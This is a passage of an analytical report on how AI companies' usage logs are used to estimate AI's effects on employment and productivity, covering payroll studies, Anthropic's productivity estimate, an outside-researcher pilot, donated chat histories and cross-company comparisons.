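*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the most prominent outside use of the Economic Index. The three Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP to track US employment by age and occupation. They ranked occupations by β and, separately, by the Index's labels (automation or augmentation) for how people use Claude on each occupation's tasks. Employment of young workers had fallen in the occupations with the most automation but showed no similar decline in those with the most augmentation.

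The August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracks 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through June 2026 and divides occupations into five groups by β exposure score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

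The 19% figure does not depend on Claude's logs, because β contains no usage data. It also cannot be compared directly with the declines of 13% in the first version and 16% in the November 2025 version, because both of those figures were adjusted for shocks to individual firms. Without that adjustment, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points since then.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Index to study why employment fell. They put each occupation's automation, augmentation and total Claude usage into one regression to separate their relationships with employment. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The difference was under 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young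 workers' employment and a small positive one with employment among workers over 40.

A general downturn in office work does not easily explain this age pattern. The pattern also held when the economists replaced the March 2025 Index data with three later releases, which gave an estimate of 8 points for the youngest workers. This is encouraging because Anthropic's classifiers and users changed a lot over that period. A classifier can get the overall automation share wrong and still rank occupations in roughly the right order, which is enough for the regression.

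The labels still describe conversations, not employers' decisions. The March 2025 release covered only consumer chats, so a student who pasted in broken code and asked for a fix helped make programming look automated. A drop in hiring could also lead to more automation, rather than result from it. If a firm stops hiring juniors because money is tight, its remaining staff may give the juniors' tasks to Claude, and the occupation will then score high on automation.

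Several other explanations are possible. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the effect remains without the technology sector, and the revision shows that it also remains after adjusting for interest rates and remote work. But adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, from 18 points to 9. That adjustment may remove a distortion, such as pandemic damage to university teaching, or part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

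Employment in exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, rising about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall, which were complete by late 2022, only undid the boom, but the end of the boom doesn't explain the remaining 17 or so.

A larger concern is that the pattern is much weaker in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample, but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations has widened since 2024, so later survey data may show it more clearly, but the 19% figure is probably too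 high for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not estimates of what AI caused.

### Are jobs more than their tasks?

In *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, Antonio Casilli rejects the whole approach, arguing that jobs are more than a sum of tasks and that a prompt does not reveal the user's occupation. He suspects that the missing young workers are still working, but that companies have turned them into freelancers, who do not appear in payroll records.

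Anthropic's January 2026 report illustrates why the first objection matters. Anthropic removed the tasks that Claude already performs from each job. Without itinerary planning, travel agents were left with ticket printing and payment collection, so their job appeared to need less skill. Property managers' work appeared to need more skill because record-keeping was removed and negotiations remained. But a travel agency has no reason to employ someone just to print tickets. It might cut the job or ask the agent to plan more complicated trips with Claude's help. We can't tell which would happen from a list of tasks.

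Task-based economists can reply that they don't have to treat a job as a simple sum of its tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used data from 2010 to 2023 and a model in which workers can move their effort between tasks. Higher average exposure to AI reduced demand for an occupation, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks offset some of the loss. If AI takes over three of a worker's ten tasks, she can spend more time on the other seven. If it does 30% of every task, the average exposure is the same, but she has no less-affected tasks to move to. This partly answers Casilli, although the model still leaves out much of what makes a set of tasks a single job, such as responsibility for mistakes or clients' trust.

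His point about prompts is right, but it affects only the results that use the Index, not the 19% gap. The freelancing hypothesis is harder to dismiss, because payroll data can't test it. A shift to freelance work could explain the gap only if it were concentrated among young people in exposed occupations and still growing in 2026. A household survey that counted employees and freelancers together could test this.

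### The productivity estimate

Anthropic has also used its logs to estimate how much AI could add to the whole economy's output per hour. Anthropic first did this in November 2025, with 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. The method adds up the following product over every task in every occupation:

(occupation's share of US wages) × (task's share of the occupation's time) × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

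For example, Claude estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. If AI cut an hour of that work to 12 minutes, the logarithm of the speedup would be ln 5, or about 1.6, and the task would contribute 0.23 × 1.6 ≈ 0.37 to the programmers' total. That total is then weighted by programmers' share of national wages to get their contribution to the economy-wide figure. Tasks that do not appear in the logs add nothing to the estimate.

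Anthropic spread the total over ten years, assuming that everyone adopts AI by the end of that period and that models don't improve. This gave an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, which would double the US rate since 2019. A gain of that size would require people to do about 11% of the economy's work, measured by wages, five times as fast.

Wages and employment come from official statistics, and the list of tasks comes from O*NET. Claude supplied almost everything else. It matched conversations to tasks, estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and estimated how workers divide their time among tasks. When Anthropic later adjusted for failures, Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

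Anthropic tested one of these judgements, the time a person needs without AI, on 1,000 software jobs with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, not far below the developers' 0.50, even though Claude saw only each job's title and description. But the test covered only software, and there is no comparable test of the figures for time with AI, which leave out any checking or rewriting after the chat ends. Claude estimated, for example, that teachers were completing 4.5 hours of curriculum work in 11 minutes.

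Claude estimated that AI cut the time for a task by about 80% overall. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one trial tasks took longer with AI. If the typical saving were 26%, the same formula would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth instead of 1.8. Those trials mostly tested older models on narrow tasks, so 0.3 may well be too low, but the result depends heavily on Claude's estimate of the time saved.

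In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from November 2025, and varied several assumptions.

| Assumption | Extra productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks save no time | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest of the job | 0.7–0.9 |
| Both of the above | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
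| Workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up | 2.2–2.6 |
| Every task succeeds, and rare tasks count too | About 5 (Claude.ai) |

To allow for failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's time saving, in logarithms, by the AI's success rate on that task. Even a sustained gain of 1.0 point would return US productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s. But the adjustment for failures is generous, because it leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI and 12 minutes with it, and the AI fails a third of the time. If the user does the work herself after each failure, the task takes an average of 32 minutes (12 with the AI, plus a third of an hour), whereas Anthropic's method implies about 20 minutes.

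The next adjustment accounts for how the tasks in a job depend on one another. A teacher who plans lessons in half the time still spends the same hours in the classroom, so the job speeds up much less than the planning. Anthropic represented this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The original estimate uses a value of 1, the lower figures in the table use 0.5, and the range of 2.2–2.6 uses 1.5. The logs contain no evidence about which value is right.

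The last row of the table is the most troubling. Tasks had to appear at least 200 times in the sample to count towards the 1.8-point estimate. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it chose this threshold because it reproduced the November result, so the agreement between the two estimates is not independent confirmation. With a threshold of 15, the estimate would have been about 5 points, because the method assumes that people throughout the economy will eventually use AI for every task that meets the threshold.

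Usage from one week in November 2025 is therefore compatible with estimates from 0.6 to 5 points. Anthropic describes the original figure as an exploration of what current use implies, not a prediction. The estimate is most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and a government can't use it to determine whether productivity is rising now. The large drop after allowing for bottlenecks is a good reason to doubt any forecast that only adds up hours saved.

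### Jobs that leave no conversation

Suppose two insurers each process 10,000 claims a month through Claude's API. One keeps its 50 claims assessors and takes on more customers. The other handles the same number of claims as before and reduces its assessors from 50 to 35 by not replacing people who leave. Their API traffic could be identical. If someone the second insurer would otherwise have hired asks Claude to improve her CV, the logs will contain a conversation about a job application, with nothing to connect it to the insurer.

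Usage logs record only people who use AI, so they omit workers whom AI has displaced and jobs that nobody advertised. Yin and Ogut similarly argue that usage data capture augmentation among users more directly than substitution in the workforce. Detecting displacement requires matching usage data with employers' staffing records.

In an Anthropic study of its own staff, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring as the company's use of agents grew, while the average employee produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. Managers also placed more weight on autonomy and judgement when hiring. But a fast-growing AI developer is an unusual employer, and the junior share can fall because the company hires more people into senior roles, even if it hires as many juniors as before.

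Anthropic relied on interviews for evidence about other companies. Its *Working with AI* (2026), published on November 23, describes 66 interviews at 58 US businesses that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who had left.

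One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it deployed an AI agent to check documents. Another decided it did not need junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Someone reading the usage logs would probably take the executives' queries as a good sign that new skills were spreading.

The interviews also show where saved time goes, which Anthropic had to assume in its productivity estimate. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) reports that, among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. One executive discovered that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Those hours would count towards Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points but add nothing to the company's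 output.

Nine companies had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, adds that contractors, especially those abroad, were affected first. This is mild evidence against Casilli's idea that companies are moving young employees into freelance work, at least among Claude's customers. It also means some losses may occur in countries whose workers appear in neither American payroll data nor the customer's logs.

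Anthropic chose the 58 companies for variety, not to represent the economy, so the two-thirds figure can't be applied to American business as a whole. All of them had bought Claude, and managers may find it easier to attribute a hiring freeze to AI than to admit that sales are weak. They may also be reluctant to discuss layoffs with a supplier. Still, the interviews are consistent with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that the gap for young workers came from reduced hiring and that young people in exposed jobs had not become more likely to leave them. Two such different methods are unlikely to share the same errors, so slower hiring is the most credible early effect of AI on jobs. Neither method shows what happened to the people these companies would otherwise have hired, some of whom may have found equally good work elsewhere while others stopped looking.

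## How far outsiders can check the figures

The evidence on slower hiring is fairly persuasive because part of it comes from payroll records that no AI developer controls. Usage figures rarely have a second, independent source, but outsiders can test them in several ways. The tests that rely least on the publisher can catch the most basic errors, though they usually use smaller and less typical samples.

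| Check | What the publisher supplies | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis of released totals | The totals | Fragile statistics, outliers, conclusions that don't follow | Wrong labels, wrong locations, a faulty sample |
| Outsiders' questions run on company systems | Conversations, software, staff and permission | Results that depend on how the company worded its question | Wrong labels on real traffic, a faulty sample |
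| Donated conversations | An export file for each user | Wrong labels, uses missing from the category list | Mistakes in how the company sampled its own logs |
| Population surveys | Nothing | Missing users and rival products | Errors in the details of what people did |
| Comparison between publishers | Each company's totals | Errors peculiar to one company | Errors the companies share |

### Redoing the arithmetic

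Anthropic releases country totals with its Economic Index, so anyone can rerun its calculations. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that 1% more income per head goes with about 0.7% more Claude use per head, and concluded that income explains uneven adoption well. At that rate, a country with twice another's income per head would use Claude about 62% more per head.

In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) disputed this for countries in the middle of the income range. Strauss, who works at the AI Disclosures Project, split 114 countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each. The slope was 0.76 in the poorest group, 0.63 in the richest and only 0.44 in the middle one, which runs from South Africa to Poland and includes Brazil, Mexico and Thailand. A slope of 0.44 means that doubling income goes with about 36% more use.

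The Seychelles, in the middle group, has a usage score many times higher than any comparable country's. In a companion essay, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), Strauss suggests that much of this traffic comes from people elsewhere using VPNs or proxies. The islands have only about 100,000 inhabitants, so a modest number of foreign users could multiply the per-person figure. Among the other 37 countries in the group, income explains about 17% of the variation in Claude use. Strauss thinks Anthropic should have left the Seychelles out, which seems right, although removing the most influential outliers changes the slope for all countries by only about 5%. Strauss could see from the published data that the score was odd, but only Anthropic could investigate where the users were.

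The slope of 0.44 is also much less certain than it looks. In a regression with one explanatory variable, a reader can work out the standard error from the slope, the share of variation explained (*R*²) and the number of countries (*n*):

standard error = slope · √((1 − *R*²) / (*R*² · (*n* − 2))).

A slope of 0.44 with an *R*² of 0.17 across 37 countries implies a standard error of about 0.16, so the true slope could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.77. That range includes the slopes of both other groups and Anthropic's estimate for all countries. Strauss objects that Anthropic's interval, 0.61 to 0.77, excludes 0.44, but that interval is for the average slope across all countries, not the slope within a third of them. When Strauss allowed the slope to vary between groups, the interval for the overall slope widened to between 0.33 and 0.74, which still contains Anthropic's estimate.

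The low share of variation explained is partly a result of splitting the countries into groups. Suppose income explains 75% of the variation across all countries, and the slope is the same in every group. In a group whose incomes are only a third as spread out, income will explain 25% of the variation.

Strauss concludes from a flatter line that middle-income countries are adopting AI beyond what their income predicts and don't need to wait to get richer. But a flatter line only means that use differs less between the richer and poorer countries in the group. Whether the group as a whole uses AI more than expected depends on the line's height. Strauss's own growth figures are also evidence against the conclusion. Between August and November 2025, Claude use grew by 14% in the median middle-income country, compared with 22% in the median poor country and 26% in the median rich one.

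Strauss's other objection is stronger. After the January report, a Financial Times headline presented rich countries' heavier use of AI as a risk to equality, and Anthropic's head of economics told the newspaper that living standards could diverge if productivity gains appeared where people adopted AI early. Anthropic's regression relates income to use but doesn't show whether use raises productivity, which is what would make living standards diverge. Low Claude use in a country may also just mean that people there prefer ChatGPT. This objection holds whatever the regression's slope is, and anyone can check it without access to the conversations.

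### Outside questions on Anthropic's systems

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams use its logs to study their own questions. The teams were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

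| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 249,834 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
| Subject | How people and AI divide the work | How people feel while using Claude | How much time coding agents save |
| Share of groups edited or withheld | 1.9% | 3.33%, plus all results for one question | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in those groups | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
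| Results released with the pilot | Full paper | Early findings | Early findings |

The samples came from the Free, Pro and Max plans in April and May 2026. They included no Team, Enterprise or API data, so none of the teams could study how large employers use Claude. METR's sample included only users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. It covered the weeks around the release of a new model so that METR could compare usage before and after.

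The outside researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic's staff helped them phrase these in a form that Anthropic Insights could process. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams approved the final versions. Anthropic then ran the analysis on its own servers and paid for it. Staff read every group description before handing over the results. The researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and share a first draft.

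According to Anthropic, its contracts let it review the teams' work for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise, the teams could publish whatever they found, including results inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of the method. The terms are good on paper, but Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, so the pilot did not test how it would treat a hostile applicant.

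Anthropic also made the final decision on which results to share. It reports that it shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld only those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. The Stanford team describes the removals differently, as fewer than 5% of conversations that did not comply with Anthropic's usage policies. Readers would need to know which description is right to judge how common misuse is, but they can't tell from the published data because it omits the withheld groups.

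Anthropic strongly suspected that poor wording in the question removed from the Oxford study had produced misleading descriptions. Here too, no outsider could read the conversations to confirm that the wording was to blame. The explanation is plausible, because Claude will usually find a fault when a question asks it to name one in every conversation. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of a description that turns agreement with a user into "uncritical sycophancy".

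Anthropic published the exact results that the three teams received, so other researchers can recheck the teams' calculations. Before publication, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. The audit did not test whether the results were accurate.

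#### What the three teams found

The Stanford team's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is the most complete product of the pilot. It classifies tasks by how much harm a mistake could do, how visible the mistake would be to others and how hard it would be to undo. It rates the task as consequential or high-stakes in 56% of the conversations that contained one. Anthropic summarises this as over half of Claude conversations, but 34% of conversations contained no task, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Similarly, the finding that Claude actively teaches in 67% of conversations leaves out the roughly 30% in which users weren't trying to learn anything, so the share of all conversations is about 47%.

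Shao and colleagues also measured who was in charge. A person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude worked with little or no human input in 18%. Anthropic had classified 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automation the previous November. The 18% and 45% figures are compatible because someone who asks for a single translation may be directing the work, but the conversation can still count as automation under Anthropic's definition. Someone who wants to know how often people hand their work to Claude could therefore cite either figure, depending on the definition they use, even though both come from the same company's logs and the same family of classifiers.

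People took more care when more was at stake. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for tasks with no lasting consequences and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, and the share in which users took Claude's output without changes fell from 21% to 13%. However, users reworked the output less often in high-stakes conversations (52%) than in consequential but lower-stakes ones (60%), and more often asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most, but asking for an explanation can also be a form of oversight, so these figures alone don't show whether it does.

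The study's main weakness is that the team could do little to test its labels. For each question, Shao and colleagues took ten conversations from WildChat and compared Claude's labels with their own. Accuracy started at 56%, and they reworded the questions until it reached 100% on the same ten conversations. Because they had adjusted the questions to fit those conversations, the final score doesn't show how accurate Claude would be on new ones. Even if Claude had labelled ten new conversations perfectly, its true accuracy could plausibly have been as low as about 70%. The team also ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, which showed that the labels were spread across several categories but not that they were correct.

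Anthropic acknowledges that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Its researchers refine their questions over several weeks of trial runs, but the outside teams couldn't, because every set of results needed a new privacy review. The outside studies are more independent than Anthropic's, but their labels may therefore be less accurate.

The Oxford team found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment also resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing. These results need particular caution because Claude rated both the user's feelings and its own behaviour from the same transcript. A cheerful exchange could therefore raise both ratings even if the feelings and behaviour did not affect each other. Anthropic's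 original 2024 validation tests also did not cover questions about emotions or model behaviour.

METR compared Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would have taken without AI with how long they actually took. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time, and that Claude's estimates correlate with completion times from an earlier study of developers. METR had already tried this method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found that they completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. METR called this a "soft upper bound" and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy assumes that AI makes the average task about five times as fast, so METR's warning applies to it as well.

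METR's project also comes closest to having two teams examine similar data. It overlaps with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Comparing the two will be useful once METR has finished. However, Anthropic put METR in touch with its own economists during the pilot, and believes this improved both projects, so any agreement will be slightly weaker evidence than if the teams had worked separately.

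#### Meta's election studies

Meta's research on the 2020 US election shows that a partnership with good rules can still go wrong. The company worked with 17 academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* describes terms much like those of Anthropic's pilot, including a right to publish without interference. Meta did not pay the academics, and its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes them as fully independent.

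Meta's project also had an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed the work throughout and commented on it publicly. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and argued that it should not be a model for later collaborations. As an example, he says in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that Meta's researchers expected the experiments that changed people's feeds to show only small effects, and that they pushed to finish those papers first. Even if every paper were sound, the public would hear the reassuring results before the others.

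Anthropic's partners chose their own questions, which reduces this danger. But Anthropic decided who took part, which customers' data to leave out and how long the teams had, and it does not describe an observer like Wagner. Such an observer could, for example, have watched Anthropic's staff review the Oxford results and reported whether removing one question was justified. Anthropic says the pilot was slow and expensive, and it has not decided whether it can expand it.

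### Conversations that users give away

Through data donation, users can give researchers the text that companies don't publish. They export their chat history and share it, usually for a small payment. Researchers can then read the conversations and test the labels.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) provide the most direct comparison with OpenAI's figures, in a paper with the same main title as OpenAI's, *How People Use ChatGPT*. They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The participants donated 202,590 conversations dating from December 2022 to February 2026, after a program on their own computers removed names and contact details. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then used OpenAI's published instructions to classify the conversations by topic and intent, and Anthropic's to classify them by purpose.

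| | Donated conversations, four countries | OpenAI's sample, worldwide, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | about 29% |
| Seeking information | 22.0% | 24% |
| Writing | 21.5% | 24% |
| Technical help | 8.5% | about 5% |
| Work | 20.8% | 27% |
| Expressing | about 20% by the end of the period | 11% |

The topic shares are very similar, which makes a large error in OpenAI's figures less likely. But OpenAI counts messages while this study counts conversations, and the two cover different countries and periods, so some differences may have cancelled out. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used one of OpenAI's models to assign the topics. If OpenAI's instructions lead a model to mistake one topic for another, both studies probably contain the same mistake.

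Donated data is valuable because outsiders can read the text and check the labels. One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand without seeing the model's answers. The researcher and the model agreed on the conversation's purpose 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement). The model's most common error, in 15 of the 194, was to label a personal conversation as work. If those 194 are typical, that error alone adds nearly 8 points to the work share. The model made only about eight other errors, so the true work share would be about 13–17% instead of 21%, depending on how many of those eight were work conversations it missed. Anthropic uses the same instructions with its own models on its own users' conversations, so its error rate may be quite different, but outsiders have no way to measure it.

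The Expressing label did much worse. The human reader agreed with the label for only 35% of the conversations the classifier labelled Expressing, though the classifier found 78% of the real ones. If those rates held at the end of the period, a measured share of 20% would correspond to a true share of about 9% (0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78). This estimate is rough because the sample is small. It is also hard to compare with OpenAI's 11%, because OpenAI's category is a catch-all, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted only emotions, statements and reflections.

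Donated histories also let researchers follow the same person over several years, which OpenAI's analysis of sign-up cohorts could not do. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 long-term users. The Expressing share rose by 13.7 points on average and increased for 81% of the users, so newcomers can't explain the rise. The classifier's errors might explain part of it. One of the researchers read a sample of these conversations and found that nearly all contained a practical request along with the personal disclosure. If people learned to put more personal background into ordinary requests, the classifier would have mislabelled more of those requests over time.

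Grouping the conversations by similarity, rather than by a fixed list, revealed uses that OpenAI's 24 topics hide. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2% of conversations. Current affairs made up 7.0% in Nigeria, and ways to earn money online made up nearly 6% in both India and Pakistan. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan but not in India or Brazil.

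These shares describe the participants, not their countries' populations. About two thirds of the participants were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. All of them did paid tasks online, which probably inflates the figure for earning money, and many were students. Few had salaried office jobs, so the work share is likely to be lower than among office workers. People with something embarrassing in their history may also have declined to take part or deleted conversations first. With 1,252 participants, only four of the 21 apparent differences by age or gender remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many comparisons at once.

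#### Other donation studies

Researchers in Europe can obtain chat histories without an export button, because Article 15(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam and colleagues (2026) used this right to collect the histories of 300 ChatGPT users, along with survey answers about how they use chatbots. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), researchers extended the method to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users. Researchers didn't need the companies' permission, but the contents of the files varied. DeepSeek's, for instance, did not include the web searches its chatbot had run.

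A single panel can serve several purposes. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to judge the safety of ChatGPT's health answers. OpenAI's published shares can't be used for this because they show only how often people ask about health.

In the United States, a commercial panel pays people to share their chats. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, used it to analyse more than 1.1 million prompts that 2,626 people sent to ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. They divided these into about 395,000 conversations and identified roughly 43,100 about finance and 41,500 about health, a little over a tenth each. OpenAI's topic list has no category for finance, so its results don't show how common these conversations are. The panel members are paid volunteers, and Wang and colleagues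 count tax and business finance too, so finance's share among all users could be quite different.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella decided not to publish the conversations people donated, because conversations covering several years of someone's life can identify them even without their name. They released the labels, instructions and code, and plan to let academics apply to see part of the text. Other researchers can therefore recheck the statistics freely, but they need permission to check the labels against the text.

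#### Population surveys

Surveys of the whole population can show how many people a usage figure misses. The national survey published by Equitable Growth found that 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026, while Microsoft's figure for the same quarter was 33.0%. The age ranges differ slightly, and respondents may have counted AI features inside search engines and office software, which Microsoft leaves out. People who rarely use AI may also have answered yes. Even so, Microsoft's figure is probably well below the actual share of Americans who use AI.

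Surveys can't confirm or refute OpenAI's figure that 27% of messages are about work, because few respondents could estimate that share for their own messages.

### Whether the publishers agree with one another

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reached the same result from separate logs, one company's mistake would be unlikely to explain it. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) brought together the three companies' country data in *The Jagged Global Economy*. They first calculated how exposed each of 141 countries is to AI by weighting each occupation's exposure score by the number of people who work in it. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, scored highest, and Burundi, where most people farm, scored lowest. They then tested how well these scores predicted each company's figures.

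| Publisher | What the country figure measures | Period | Variation explained by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude use per working-age person | February 5–12, 2026 | 77% |
| OpenAI | Rank by ChatGPT messages per person | 2025 | 81% |
| Microsoft | Share of working-age people using AI tools | First quarter of 2026 | 61% |

All three companies therefore find more AI use in countries with more exposed jobs. Murugan and colleagues cite this as support for their exposure scores, and it also suggests that none of the three country rankings is badly wrong. However, exposure added almost nothing to the predictions once they accounted for national income and the share of white-collar jobs. In all three datasets, richer countries with more office work clearly use more AI. Microsoft's scaling by device ownership produces some of that pattern by itself.

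The main results compare each company's data with the exposure scores, not with the other companies' data, and two measures can both follow a third without following each other closely. If measures *a* and *b* have correlations *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ with exposure, the correlation between them must lie in the range

*r*ₐ · *r*ᵦ ± √((1 − *r*ₐ²)(1 − *r*ᵦ²)).

For Anthropic and Microsoft, the correlations with exposure are about 0.88 and 0.78 (the square roots of 0.77 and 0.61). If both figures covered the same countries, the correlation between the two companies' data could be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.98. The two datasets would match closely for nearly every country at the top of that range. At the bottom, both would still show Luxembourg using more AI than Burundi, but they would often differ on how countries with similar economies compare, which is the comparison a government would most want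 to be reliable. The data are public, so outsiders could easily calculate the correlation directly.

OpenAI publishes only each country's rank, which limits such comparisons. The country in tenth place might have almost the same number of messages per person as the one in eleventh, or twice as many. Murugan and colleagues had to convert the ranks into percentiles for the 88 countries that also had exposure scores. The three companies' figures also cover different periods, so nobody can use them to test whether growth in use sped up in the same country at the same time for all three. Agreement on that would be more useful than similar rankings for judging the spread of AI while it is happening.

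Even if several companies' figures agreed closely, they could share the same errors. For example, the companies might count VPN users in the wrong country or leave out AI built into other companies' software.

### Who can get at the raw logs

No outsider has reproduced any of the headline figures from raw logs, including OpenAI's figure for the share of messages that are for work, Anthropic's split between automation and augmentation, and Microsoft's AI User Share. Outside academics have co-written some of the studies, and the pilot teams chose their own questions, but in every case the company's systems produced the counts. Outsiders who reanalyze the data start from those counts, and those who study donated conversations are looking at a different set of people.

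Access rules in 2026 do little to help outsiders check the figures. Several developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments at that year's AI summit in India, which include a promise to publish statistics on real-world use before the next summit. The promise covers only "anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data", according to the wording quoted by Murugan and colleagues. It could lead more companies to publish figures, but it would not let anyone else check them.

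Companies must comply with the GDPR's right of access, but the right belongs to individuals. A researcher therefore has to persuade users one at a time to share their data, and those who agree are not a random sample. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service as one of these. The access is for research into risks to society, which might not include routine checks of economic statistics.

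A national statistics office would be well suited to such a check, since it already handles confidential records from businesses. None appears to have published figures calculated from an AI developer's logs. The check would not take much work. To test a claim that 27% of messages are for work, staff could draw 1,000 messages at random from the full logs and label them by hand. The sampling error would be about plus or minus three percentage points, which is small enough to expose a serious mistake. Privacy is a harder problem, because someone would have to read messages from users who had not agreed to it.

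Data donors could help outsiders check the figures. Suppose 1,000 people gave researchers their ChatGPT histories and allowed OpenAI to run its usual analysis on their accounts. The researchers could label the conversations by hand and compare their totals with OpenAI's for the same people and months. Any difference would have to come from the labelling or the counting, because both analyses would use the same conversations. This test would not check OpenAI's sampling, so the company would also need to let an outsider see the code that selects accounts and messages for its published figures.

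## How the publisher's interests can shape what is measured and released

A company can give a misleading picture of AI's effects through its choices about what to study and release, even if every number it publishes is correct. Even a perfect check of OpenAI's sampling code, for example, would test only the figures that OpenAI decided to publish.

### What each company stands to gain or lose

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and a stated public purpose. That lets its directors publish research that hurts sales but doesn't require them to.

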